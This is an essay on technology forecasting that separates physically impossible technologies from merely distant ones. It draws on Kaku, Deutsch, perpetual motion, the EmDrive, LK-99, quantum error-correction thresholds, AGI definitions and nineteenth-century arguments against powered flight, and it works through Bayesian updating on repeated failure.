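# Telling physically impossible technologies from merely distant ones

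## What a forecaster means by impossible or distant

A technology is physically impossible if the laws of nature rule it out, whatever knowledge, materials or money its builders have. It is merely distant if no known law forbids it but nobody yet knows how to build it or can afford to. Telling the two apart is an old problem in technology forecasting. Eminent scientists dismissed aeroplanes, space rockets and nuclear power only a few decades or less before they arrived, and the writer Arthur C. Clarke made a well-known collection of such mistakes. Scientists were right, however, to dismiss perpetual motion machines, which are supposed to do work for ever without fuel. People now disagree in the same way about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system able to do the range of intellectual work humans do. Some think nobody can ever build it, and others think it already exists.

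### Five meanings of "it can't be done"

People say "it can't be done" to make at least five different claims, and a forecaster has to find out which one the speaker means.

In the strongest sense, a technology is impossible if it contradicts itself or mathematics, so no discovery in physics could make it possible. An example is a program that shortens every computer file and can always restore the original. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits, but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files. At least two originals would therefore have the same compressed version, and the program could not restore both correctly.

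A claim that something breaks a law of nature is slightly weaker, since physicists can be wrong about a law. The usual example of something that would break one is sending a message faster than light.

Some things can't be done with known materials and methods. David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* gives the example of a simple nuclear-fusion reactor, which was beyond the technology of the day, although physicists were confident that no law forbade it.

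Cost is a separate objection. The physicist Charles Adler, interviewed in *When Sci-Fi Predicts the Future* (Wright, 2021), thinks a space elevator (a cable that vehicles climb into orbit) could obey the laws of nature but would probably cost more than any government or company could pay. Cost isn't the only obstacle, though, because nobody can yet make a strong enough cable at anything like the required length.

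Last, the forecaster may mean only that something will not happen by a stated date. "No crew will land on Mars before 2035" is a claim about schedules and is compatible with a landing in 2036.

Adler adds safety, regulation and social norms to the list of obstacles, and points out that any one obstacle is enough to keep an idea from being realised. When he spoke, flying cars were already on sale for a few hundred thousand dollars, but regulators would have to rewrite the transport rules before anyone could land one in a residential street. Forecasters therefore also need to define "arrival", because a working prototype can come decades before a machine in ordinary use.

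Forecasters usually go wrong by establishing one of the weaker claims and announcing a stronger one. This is easy to do because an impossibility argument always needs premises about the design as well as a physical law, and those premises often go unstated. In Prospect's *The impossible made possible* (2008), the theoretical physicist Michio Kaku describes making this mistake himself. He used to tell his optics students that invisibility was impossible because of Snell's law, the rule for how light bends as it passes from one material into another. In 2006 physicists at Duke University and Imperial College built rings, out of copper and other materials with tiny circuits inside, that hid an object from microwaves. Kaku's argument had assumed a uniform material, and the rings were not uniform.

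### Kaku's three classes

Kaku's response was to sort "impossibilities" into three classes.

| Class | Relation to physical law | Kaku's time span | Some of his examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | violates no known law | a few decades to a century | invisibility, teleportation, force fields, starships |
| II | does not seem to violate any law | centuries to millennia | time travel, faster-than-light travel through wormholes |
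| III | violates known laws | only if physicists revise those laws | perpetual motion, seeing the future |

Kaku's scheme is popular and handy, but it mixes the question of whether physical law allows a technology with the question of when it might be built. Classes I and II are nearly the same in their relation to physical law and differ mostly in a guess about timing. The labels also hide the differences in physics that do exist. Kaku writes that the energy needed to open and stabilise a wormhole stretches the limits of what physicists know, so the status of wormholes under physical law is closer to "unknown" than to "allowed".

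The classes also depend heavily on the wording of the task. Kaku puts teleportation in Class I, because physicists have teleported photons and atoms, but puts teleporting a whole person in Class II. *Mission impossible*, a review of Kaku's book in Physics World, gives an example that he missed. British scientists in the 1930s looked into a radio "death ray" for destroying enemy aircraft and quickly found that it could not work, but in the process they discovered a way to detect aircraft by radio, which became radar. A forecaster who had classed every use of radio beams against aircraft as impossible would have wrongly ruled out radar.

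### Deutsch's thesis

Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, holds that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. In the passage that in/congruent's *Travelling at the speed of light* (2023) reproduces from his book, he sorts every conceivable transformation of physical objects into three kinds. Some never happen because a law forbids them. Others happen by themselves, as when stars form out of hydrogen. The rest happen only where the right knowledge is present, as when people turn raw materials into a radio telescope.

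Deutsch argues that if no technology could ever bring about some transformation, whatever its builders knew, that permanent failure would be a testable regularity in nature. He holds that every regularity in nature has an explanation, and that the explanation of this one would itself be a law of nature or a consequence of one. The laws of nature would therefore forbid the transformation.

*Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) defines possible and impossible tasks exactly. A task is a set of permitted starting states, each paired with the end states that count as success. It is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could retain the ability to perform it again. Otherwise it is impossible. The specification must include every necessary input and unavoidable waste product, so a wheel that turns forever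 on an outside power supply is not a perpetual motion machine.

Deutsch also shows why the choice of explanation for a failure matters. An inventor may hear, correctly, that his perpetual motion machine fails because one axle exerts too little torque on the wheel, and he will go home and fit a better axle. If he understands that a working version would violate a conservation law, he can stop trying to build one.

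*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* argues that the thesis has real content because it denies that there is any barrier beyond physical law. This is a reply to the charge that the thesis is a tautology, telling us only that people who know how to solve a problem know how to solve it. The reply seems fair, since the thesis rules out, for instance, machines that physics permits but human engineers could never build, however much they learned.

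But the thesis is of limited use to a forecaster, because an allowed technology may always need more resources than anyone has, or may never be found. Deutsch's wording covers a transformation "in a given time with given resources", so a task may be achievable with a star's energy output but forbidden with a power station's. There is also no guarantee that anyone will acquire the necessary knowledge. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who chooses in each period which of several projects to fund, when at most one can succeed. In this model, if the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until the innovation is found, but there is a positive probability that this perfectly rational search goes on for ever without success. Real funders lose patience sooner than the model's researcher does.

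### Two numbers instead of one

A forecast therefore needs two separate quantities. Let p be the chance that the technology is possible at all, and F(T) the chance that it arrives by year T if it is possible. Then

P(arrival by year T) = p × F(T).

An impossible technology has a chance of zero at every date. The chance for a merely distant one starts near zero and climbs. Over a short period the two can look identical, which is one reason why people confuse them. Imagine one forecaster who gives a machine only a 10 per cent chance of being possible, but expects it within a median of 20 years if it is. Another is sure that it is possible and expects a median wait of about 270 years. Both put the chance of seeing it within 20 years at 5 per cent. Over 200 years the first forecaster's figure rises to 10 per cent and stops there, while the second's reaches 40 per cent and keeps going. (F(T) need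 not climb all the way to 1, since an allowed technology may never come. These examples assume that it does, with the same chance of success in every year.)

The two quantities also respond differently to failure. After t years without success, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a new value for p:

p(new) = p × (1 − F(t)) / [p × (1 − F(t)) + (1 − p)].

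A forecaster might start with a probability p = 0.5 that a technology is possible, and a median wait of 50 years if it is. The chance that a possible technology would arrive within 50 years, F(50), is then 0.5. If 50 years pass without it, p falls to 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. With a median wait of 500 years, F(50) is only about 0.07, and p falls to roughly 0.48 after the same 50 years.

| Years of failure | p, if the median wait is 50 years | p, if the median wait is 500 years |
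|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

Failure to build a technology is evidence that it is impossible only to the extent that success was expected by then. Fifty years of failed attempts is a strong argument against people who promised results in ten years, but a very weak one against someone who said from the start that it would take five hundred.

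The likelihood ratio, which can be used for any kind of evidence, is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Multiplying the prior odds between the hypotheses by this ratio gives the updated odds. Fifty years of failure are certain if the machine is impossible and have a probability of 0.5 if it is possible with a 50-year median, so the ratio is 2, and even odds become two to one in favour of impossibility. With the 500-year median, the ratio is 1.07. Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1, so it should not change the odds, even if it looks striking.

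People are bad at this kind of reasoning. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students about a letter that has an 80 per cent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After seven drawers have been searched and found empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped to one in three. The chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from one in ten to one in three, because only one drawer is left. In this and a matching problem about a late bus, none of the 61 students got the numbers right, and only 12 saw that the overall chance falls while the immediate chance rises.

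Technology forecasters should be careful with the comforting half of that result. The chance of finding the item in the next drawer rises only because the searcher knows how many drawers there are. If a technology, assuming it is possible, has the same chance of arriving each year and no final year by which it must arrive, the chance that it arrives next year falls along with p.

Tom Davidson's 2021 AGI forecast, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, deliberately ignored what AI systems could do. It put a 20 per cent weight on AGI being impossible and counted each year without AGI from 1956 as a failure. By 2020, that weight had risen to 21 per cent if the assumed chance of success in the first year was 1 in 1,000, and to 67 per cent if it was 1 in 10. Davidson thought such a large jump implausible and took it as a reason to reject the 1 in 10 starting figure. He also tried models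 in which several breakthroughs must all come before AGI. In those models, the yearly chance starts very low and rises for decades, so the early failures provide almost no evidence.

### What counts as AGI

None of this works until the forecaster says what is supposed to arrive, and for AGI that is unusually hard. In the broad sense AGI is an AI system able to do the range of intellectual work humans do, and some definitions add physical work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, collect the main rivals:

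- OpenAI's charter sets the bar at most economically valuable work.
- Some forecasters require a system to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Hendrycks and colleagues proposed the abilities of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, a scale on which GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57.
- Other definitions ask for the automation of AI research itself.

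Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. The definition therefore includes affordability, the obstacle that stops the space elevator.

Wording can affect a forecast more than anything else. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify.

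Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of "the AGI era" when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's CEO, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a similar dispute over a 2023 claim to have seen "sparks" of AGI in a language model. The two sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted, which more evidence about the model could not have settled. Anyone who argues that AGI is impossible also has to name the definition, because under a loose enough definition AGI already exists and p is 1.

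### The costs of being wrong

A forecaster who calls a distant technology impossible gives up too early or leaves others unprepared when it comes. Sarma and colleagues list regulators in disarray and dangerous capabilities released without safeguards as risks of being unprepared for AGI. Calling an impossible technology distant wastes money and working lives on refinements that cannot make it work. It also does less visible harm. Preparing for the technology takes resources away from present problems, and premature regulation can favour large incumbents and discourage an unknowable amount of research.

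Sarma and colleagues recommend measures that are useful whichever forecast is right, such as government expertise in evaluating AI systems. They are wary of the common argument that one should plan for early arrival because the first error is so much worse, since a catastrophic enough possibility can justify almost any amount of spending. Their advice is sensible for someone preparing for a technology, but it is little use to an investor who has to decide whether to pay for the machine itself and must therefore estimate p.

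## Checking a proposal against physical law

A sound impossibility argument starts from a law that physicists have tested well outside the case in dispute. The next step is to derive a contradiction between that law and what the device is supposed to do. The derivation must apply to every design that could do the job, including designs nobody has drawn yet. Kaku's old argument against invisibility had a good law and a correct derivation, and failed only because the derivation didn't apply to every such design.

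Most laws of physics describe what will happen if an engineer does a certain thing, but a few rule out a result whatever she does. Crease (2007), in *No-way physics*, recalls that the mathematician Edmund Whittaker called these "postulates of impotence". Under each one, "all attempts to do a certain thing, however made, are bound to fail". An engineer can therefore apply such a law to a machine without knowing how the machine works. But no finite number of experiments can prove a statement about all attempts, and Crease points out that serious physicists keep looking for loopholes and often clarify the law in the process.

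An argument that a technology is physically impossible can fail because the law doesn't hold in the new conditions, the derivation contains a mistake, the premises don't cover some design, or the argument leaves out an input. Suppose a forecaster is 99 per cent sure of the law, 98 per cent sure of the derivation and 80 per cent sure of the premises' coverage. If these probabilities are independent, she can multiply them, and she should be only about 78 per cent sure that the argument works. Nearly all of the remaining doubt comes from coverage.

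### Perpetual motion

Two laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion. The first is that the total amount of energy never changes, so no machine can keep giving out more energy than it takes in. The second is that the entropy of a closed system (roughly, its disorder) never falls, so heat does not flow by itself from a colder body to a warmer one.

The classic perpetual motion design is the overbalanced wheel. *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man* (Jenkins, 2013) describes the version that the Marquess of Worcester conceived in about 1640, in which the weights on the right always hang further from the axle than those on the left. The extra leverage of the weights on the right is supposed to keep the wheel turning that way, but the same arrangement leaves fewer weights on the right at any moment. For example, three one-kilogram weights 40 cm from the axle on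 the right exactly balance four 30 cm from it on the left. This calculation rules out only one wheel, just as the remark about torque in Deutsch's example ruled out only one axle.

John Desaguliers, the Royal Society's curator of experiments, published an argument in 1721 that covers all wheels meant to be kept turning by shifting weights. In modern terms, a weight of mass m that descends through a height h gains energy mgh from gravity, where g is the acceleration of a falling body. Raising it back to its starting height takes the same amount of energy, whatever route it follows. The net energy that gravity gives the weights over a full turn is therefore exactly zero. Friction removes energy, so the wheel slows down however many weights it has and however they shift.

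A check against physical law is reliable only if the law is correct, and in the 1710s people still disagreed about which quantity moving bodies conserve. Willem 's Gravesande, a professor at Leiden, thought it was mass times speed. A falling body's speed grows as the square root of the height it falls, so on his view a weight that falls one foot gains one unit of "motion" and needs only two units to climb four feet. If the weight falls four times, one foot at a time, and transfers its motion at each step, it delivers four units and needs two to return to the top, which leaves a surplus of two units per cycle. The derivation is valid but uses the wrong conserved quantity. When 's Gravesande dropped weights into wax and soft clay, he saw from the dents that the effect grows with the height of the fall, and so with the square of the speed. Climbing four feet therefore takes all four units. He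 withdrew the argument in 1722.

Another premise is that the energy gravity supplies depends only on the change in height. Jenkins notes that energy conservation in mechanics needs this kind of assumption about forces, a point the astronomer George Airy stressed in 1830. A force that pushed harder on the way down than it resisted on the way up could keep a wheel turning. Wind turns a windmill this way, but the wind supplies the energy.

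The Swiss mathematician Johann Bernoulli defended the most famous perpetual-motion wheel that way. Johann Bessler, also known as Orffyreus, had built a covered wheel 12 feet across in a castle of the ruler of Hesse-Kassel. In 1717–18 the ruler had the room sealed for several weeks, and when his people opened it the wheel was turning rapidly. Bernoulli accepted that gravity alone could not do this and suggested in 1722 that some other "active principle" was helping. A few years later Bessler's maid ran away and revealed that she, Bessler, his wife and his brother had taken turns driving the wheel from the next room. 's Gravesande rejected her account because he would not take a servant's word about machines.

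A machine can obey the first law and still be impossible. A ship that drew heat from the sea, turned all of it into work and left cold water behind would conserve energy. But removing heat Q from water at absolute temperature T lowers the water's entropy by Q/T, and work carries no entropy, so total entropy would fall, which the second law forbids. The impossibility depends on the ship having water of only one temperature. With tropical surface water at 25 °C and deep water at 5 °C, an engine can turn up to 1 − 278/298, or about 7 per cent, of the heat into work, and small power stations of this kind have run.

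James Clerk Maxwell looked for a loophole in the second law of thermodynamics. Crease describes Maxwell's imaginary creature, later called a demon, which opens and shuts a tiny door so that only fast molecules pass to one side of a box, making heat flow from cold to hot. The usual answer today is that the demon must eventually clear its memory, which requires energy.

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining papers on squaring the circle, the problem of constructing a square of exactly the same area as a given circle. The minute of 3 May names only this problem, but Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, writes that the ban also covered trisecting the angle and perpetual motion. The Academy had received more than 300 papers on circle squaring since 1686. The paper that prompted the ban came from a valet of the Duke of Orléans, who made π equal to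 256/81 by defining the square root of a number as one eighth of that number. The Academy explained that 70 years of experience had taught it that correcting such people was useless, and that it wanted to end a rumour that governments were offering a prize.

These are good reasons for not spending time on a proposal, but they do not prove it impossible. In 1775 nobody had proved that the circle could not be squared; Ferdinand Lindemann completed the proof in 1882. There was also no general law of energy conservation that covered heat and electricity as well as weights and levers. Physicists arrived at one in the 1840s, and only then did the case against perpetual motion apply to every kind of machine.

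### The EmDrive

The EmDrive is a closed metal cavity, wider at one end than the other. A generator fills it with microwaves, and the drive's supporters said that it then pushes itself along without expelling anything. A spacecraft with such an engine would need electricity but no propellant.

The intuition behind the tapered microwave cavity is that microwaves push harder on its large end than on its small one. They may well do so, but they also push on the sloping wall. If a sealed bottle of the same shape is filled with compressed gas and has ends of 0.05 and 0.02 square metres, the gas pushes harder on the large end by 0.03 square metres times its pressure, and its push on the sloping wall exactly cancels that difference. Microwave pressure varies from place to place, so the forces are harder to add up, but conservation of momentum gives the answer without that calculation. If nothing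 crosses the boundary, the total momentum of the cavity and the microwaves cannot change. Once the microwaves have settled into a steady pattern, their own momentum stays the same on average, so the cavity's must too.

The obvious way to get round this is to let something out. A torch does produce thrust, because light carries momentum, but only 3.3 millionths of a newton for each kilowatt. The EmDrive's claimed thrust was at least a thousandth of a newton per kilowatt, according to *High-Accuracy Thrust Measurements of the EMDrive and Elimination of False-Positive Effects* (2021), which is 300 times as much. A critic could also say that momentum conservation itself fails inside the cavity. That is a much more expensive escape than it looks, because energy conservation goes with it. A craft moving at speed v under a thrust F gains energy of motion at the rate F × v. At a thousandth of a newton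 per kilowatt, this exceeds the electrical power going in once the craft passes 1,000 km per second. From then on, it would be a perpetual motion machine. (A torch would reach that point only at the speed of light, so it never does.)

Still, several laboratories measured a thrust. Big Think reports that Chinese researchers claimed 0.72 newtons, about the weight of 72 grams. Martin Tajmar of the Dresden University of Technology also measured a thrust at first. Centauri Dreams (2015) quotes his report that he still saw thrusts near the predicted size after eliminating many sources of error. It also notes, as a warning sign, that the thrust lingered after he switched off the power. A real engine should stop pushing when the power is cut, so the lingering thrust may have come from hot metal, which takes time to cool.

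Tajmar's team then spent years improving the balance. They hung the thruster on a bearing below its suspension point, in a counterbalanced double pendulum, so that thermal expansion would not be mistaken for thrust. They powered it from an onboard battery pack, because currents in external cables can pull on a balance. They also swept through a wide band of frequencies, including several of the cavity's resonant frequencies, in case earlier null results had missed the right one. The thrust disappeared. Tajmar explained in *In a comprehensive new test, the EmDrive fails to generate any thrust* (2021) that heat from the engine had warped the scale's fastenings and shifted its zero point.

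The team's upper limit on any remaining thrust is lower than the force from shining the same power out of the back as light. The published paper puts the limit at least two orders of magnitude below the earlier results, and Tajmar told reporters it was three. The limit matters even to a forecaster who doubts momentum conservation. An unknown effect could still exist below it, but would give a spacecraft less thrust than a lamp using the same power.

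### LK-99

The Dresden measurements and momentum conservation are separate pieces of evidence, and an ordinary failed demonstration has only measurements against it. One example is LK-99, a lead mineral with copper in place of some of the lead. In July 2023, Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues in Seoul announced that it was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance and expels magnetic fields. All previously known superconductors needed either deep cold or enormous pressure. The Seoul team showed a sudden drop in resistance at about 104 °C and a video of a flake half floating above a magnet.

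Other laboratories explained both the fall in resistance and the half-floating within a few weeks. The recipe leaves copper sulphide in the sample, whose resistance falls sharply when its crystal structure changes at about 104 °C. Ordinary magnetism could account for the half-floating. A group at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart grew pure crystals without the sulphide and found that they were insulators.

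LK-99's failure showed that it is not a superconductor, but is hardly any evidence against room-temperature superconductors in general. No known law puts the highest possible superconducting temperature below room temperature. In 2019 physicists reached superconductivity at about −23 °C in a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen, squeezed to more than a million times atmospheric pressure. Suppose any one proposed recipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right if room-temperature superconductors at ordinary pressure are possible. The recipe then has a 999 in 1,000 chance of failing if they are possible and is certain to fail if they are impossible, so its failure favors impossibility by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.001.

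### Quantum computers and the threshold theorem

Critics of quantum computers did offer an argument from principle. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, physical systems that can be in either of two states or a combination of both. It should solve certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer, although nobody has ruled out a fast ordinary method. Qubits are extremely sensitive to disturbance. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI, 2024) gives error rates of about 1 in 1,000 operations for the better machines, while many applications need fewer than 1 in 10 billion.

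Theorists invented quantum error correction in 1995 and proved the threshold theorem a year later, according to *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010). The idea is to spread one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and to keep measuring whether groups of them agree, which reveals errors without revealing the stored information. A code's distance, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information without any check noticing. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors, so it takes at least four to defeat it. But a larger code also has more parts that can go wrong. Under the theorem, the extra protection wins if the physical error rate p is below some threshold value, p_th. For the codes in common use, the logical error rate is then roughly

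A × (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2),

where A is a constant. If p is half the threshold, codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 have error rates of A/4, A/8 and A/16. If p is twice the threshold, the same codes give 4A, 8A and 16A, and, as *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) puts it, the encoding becomes self-defeating.

Critics have challenged the theorem's premises about noise. *Revisiting the hopes for scalable quantum computation* (Dyakonov, 2012) lists seven assumptions, including noise that is uncorrelated in space and time, no unwanted interaction between qubits, no systematic errors, and no "leakage", in which a qubit slips out of its two states into a third. Mikhail Dyakonov, a physicist at Montpellier, objects that the proof treats these assumptions as exactly true, when no continuous quantity in the real world is ever exactly zero. Someone therefore has to work out how nearly true each assumption must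 be. If the required precision grows with the size of the computation, large quantum computers are hopeless. In *State of the art and prospects for quantum computing* (2012), he says he shares this pessimistic view.

Dyakonov had found a real gap between the theorem and the machine. But a gap in a proof that something is possible doesn't show that it is impossible, and he never derived the growth in required precision on which his pessimism depended. He offered an analogy with colliding balls, which can retrace their paths only if someone reverses their velocities with a precision that becomes absurd after many collisions. He admitted that the analogy was not directly relevant. He also quoted thresholds between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, but by 2010 theorists had a design, the surface code, with a threshold of about 0.75 per cent.

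In December 2024 Google published the first clear demonstration of error correction below the threshold. On a chip of 105 superconducting qubits, the logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the distance went up by two, reaching 0.143 per cent per cycle of correction at distance 7. The logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it. Reaching an error rate of one in a million would take a further 1,430-fold reduction. At 2.14 per step, that is ten more steps, to distance 27. A surface code of distance d needs 2d² − 1 physical qubits per logical qubit, or 1,457 at distance 27, which matches Google's figure.

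Google's experiment also produced some evidence for the critics. As errors became rarer, the logical error rate fell with only about 80 per cent of the ideal exponent, and the team suspected correlated noise. In a separate test of simpler codes at distances up to 29, the improvement stopped at about one error in 10 billion cycles because an unexplained burst hit some 30 neighbouring qubits together about once an hour. The proof rests on the assumption that correlated errors of this kind do not occur. However, a different kind of burst had struck Google's earlier chips every ten seconds and stopped the improvement at one error in a million cycles. Redesigning the circuits largely cured that problem. The limit does not look like a law of nature, because it moved by a factor of 10,000 after the redesign.

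### The critics in 2026

The company Quantinuum has since gone much further with trapped-ion qubits. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) ran codes of three sizes for 20 rounds at a time.

| Distance | Qubits used | Runs | Failures | Errors per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 in 100,000 |
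| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 in a million |

The error rate falls by an average of about twelvefold per step. The last step looks smaller, roughly eightfold, but it rests on three failures, and a steady twelvefold fall would have produced about two, so there are too few to tell whether the improvement slowed. If the twelvefold fall continued for one more step, about 121 qubits would be enough to bring the error rate below one in a million. Leakage, one of Dyakonov's forbidden errors, occurred constantly in this machine and accounted for about 41 per cent of the estimated error budget. The team pumped leaked ions back with lasers and swapped qubits regularly, and the errors still fell with distance. So at these sizes, at least one of his assumptions can fail quite badly without ruining the result. The experiment tested memory and a restricted set of operations (Clifford gates) that an ordinary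 computer can simulate easily, and a useful machine needs more.

In *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026), the mathematician Gil Kalai still holds a conjecture he made twenty years ago. Two qubits are entangled when neither has a definite state of its own. Kalai conjectures that whenever two physical qubits are entangled, they are subject to noise that wipes out both together, about as often as this happens in a single operation joining two qubits. In the standard theory, engineers can avoid this by entangling two qubits through a third. Suppose each of the two operations wipes out its pair with probability 0.005, or 1 in 200. Both operations must fail for the noise to wipe out the two end qubits together, so the standard theory puts the probability at 0.005², or 1 in 40,000, while Kalai expects it to stay near 1 in 200.

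Critics of the conjecture object that noise can't depend on whether qubits are entangled. Kalai replies that it doesn't have to depend on entanglement directly, because the physical processes that produce entanglement would also produce the correlated noise. If he is right, errors would hit many qubits at once, with severe consequences for error correction. He proves this in a simple model in which noise hits each pair of qubits together with probability t/3. For the 37 qubits that hold the data in Quantinuum's largest code, his formula gives a probability of at least 0.24t that ten or more are hit in the same round. If t is 1 in 1,000, roughly the error rate of the best two-qubit operations, the experiment's 580,000 rounds should have contained about 140 such events. The code is guaranteed to correct only three errors, so it would often fail during these events, yet there were only three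 failures in all. The comparison is rough and assumes that the joint noise reaches nearly every pair in every round. That strong version of the conjecture now looks hard to defend, but a version in which fewer pairs are affected could survive.

Kalai devised his conjecture by asking what sort of noise would make error correction fail, and he doesn't think it should by itself change anyone's mind about quantum computers. He doesn't expect anyone to prove mathematically that they are impossible, or to derive this from accepted physics. Unlike the case against perpetual motion, his derivation doesn't start from an established law. He puts more weight on an argument he developed with Guy Kindler, that a constant level of noise destroys whatever makes a quantum computer's output hard to imitate. But that argument applies to machines without error correction, so it doesn't cover the designs that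 matter most. He also distrusts much of the experimental record, and sees no conclusive evidence that anyone has met even a 20-qubit benchmark that Google claimed to have passed in 2019.

Kalai's conjecture makes testable predictions. An experiment with three or four qubits could directly test whether the joint noise shrinks when the entanglement is indirect, though Kalai concedes that few experimenters think it worth their time. He would also expect nobody to produce a distance-15 surface code with noise as mild as error correction requires. *The Threshold Theorem in Watts* (2026) proposes measuring energy use instead. If Kalai is right, the equipment that keeps errors nearly independent must do more with each generation of machine, and each further improvement should take more energy than the last. If that energy stayed flat when all of it was counted, that would be evidence against his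 conjecture.

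## What birds and scaling laws showed about powered flight

In the fifteen years before the Wright brothers flew, two American scientists argued that no powered machine heavier than air could carry a person. The geologist Joseph Le Conte reasoned from the weight of the heaviest flying birds, and the astronomer Simon Newcomb from the fact that a machine's weight grows faster than its wing area as it is enlarged. Both started from facts, but their premises, like those of Kaku's argument against invisibility, didn't cover the designs other people were working on.

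### Le Conte's heaviest bird

Le Conte published *The Problem of a Flying Machine* in 1888 and revised his argument in 1894. In the 1888 version, he observed that no flying animal weighs much more than 50 pounds (23 kg). He held that engineers could not hope to build a machine nearly as effective as an animal, so a flying machine could not exceed that weight either. Since a machine with its fuel and an engineer on board would weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds, he concluded that a flying machine was physically impossible.

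The weak step is the comparison between animals and engines. The most important comparison for flight is engine weight per horsepower. The engineer Octave Chanute collected figures for this in the *Conclusion* (1894) to his survey of flying machines. The last line of the table comes from Orville Wright's *How We Made The First Flight* (1913).

| Source of power | Pounds per horsepower |
|---|---|
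| Lightest electric motors, 1890 | 130 |
| Lightest gas engines, 1890 | 88 |
| Lightest steam engines in use, 1890 | 60 |
| A bird's flight muscles, ordinary flight | 20 |
| Lawrence Hargrave's steam engine, by 1894 | 10.7 |
| Hiram Maxim's steam engine, by 1894 | 8 |
| The Wrights' petrol engine, 1903 | 15 |

Le Conte was about right for the engines in ordinary use when he first wrote, but he treated a fact about those engines as a limit on all future ones, and six years later that limit no longer held. There had been a warning twenty years before he wrote. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* (1869) reported that a Mr Stringfellow had won a prize in London for a steam engine that delivered slightly more than one horsepower and weighed 13 pounds with its boiler, but without water or fuel.

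Birds have a second handicap that a machine can avoid. Flapping reverses the strain on a wing at every beat, so the wing has to be heavy to withstand it. Chanute estimated that in a flapping machine big enough for one man, the frame and the man would take up at least three-quarters of the weight, leaving at most a quarter for the motor. He thought the motor could take up half the weight if the wings were fixed. The engineers' main advantage was that they could hold the wing still, brace it, and send the power through a propeller, not that they had better materials. Chanute considered a feather's quill stronger than an equal weight of steel.

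### Newcomb's square and cube

Newcomb's argument is better known and harder to answer. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he imagines two flying machines that are identical except that one is twice as large in every dimension. The larger one has eight times the volume, and so eight times the weight, but only four times the wing area. Each square foot of its wing must therefore carry twice the load, a consequence of the square-cube law. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flying machine would be the smallest one possible, built by a watchmaker and able to carry nothing heavier than an insect.

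Newcomb returned to the subject in The Independent on 22 October 1903, in an article he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (Newcomb, 1906). He describes a tiny machine that flies round a room carrying a button. Its inventor then builds one twice the size, which may carry two or three buttons but never more than four, because its wings can support only four times the original total weight, while the machine itself weighs eight times as much. After enough doublings, the machine can't lift itself at all.

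Newcomb also compared flight to squaring the circle, but he regarded the scaling law as the fundamental difficulty. His conclusion was narrower than people often remember. He ruled out only long-distance flight with known substances, machinery and forms of force. He was willing to reconsider if someone found both a new force and a material a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way to reverse gravity. But he thought he had demonstrated this conclusion as completely as anyone can demonstrate a physical fact.

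The square-cube law holds surprisingly well in nature. Scientific American's 1869 article gave measurements by a M. de Lucy of Paris, who found that an Australian crane weighs 339 times as much as a sparrow, but the sparrow has seven times as much wing for its weight. If the two birds had the same shape, the figure would be the cube root of 339, or 6.97. The crane weighs three million times as much as a gnat, and the gnat has 140 times as much wing for its weight, where the law gives 144.

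Cranes are evidence against a fixed limit on the load that a square foot of wing can support. Under such a limit, no animal with a gnat's proportions could grow to nearly the size of a crane and still fly.

### What doubling the size costs

Newcomb left speed out of his scaling calculation. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρV²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the airflow. In level flight the lift equals the weight, so the speed needed rises with the square root of the load on each unit of wing. Doubling every length doubles that load. The larger machine must therefore fly √2 times as fast, or about 41 per cent faster.

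Chanute's figures for birds show the same relation. He calculated that a swallow, with 3.62 square feet of wing per pound, must fly at 23 miles per hour to stay up, and that a duck, with 0.44 square feet per pound, must fly at 66. The swallow has 8.2 times as much wing per pound as the duck, and the duck must fly about 2.9 times as fast, which is the square root of 8.2.

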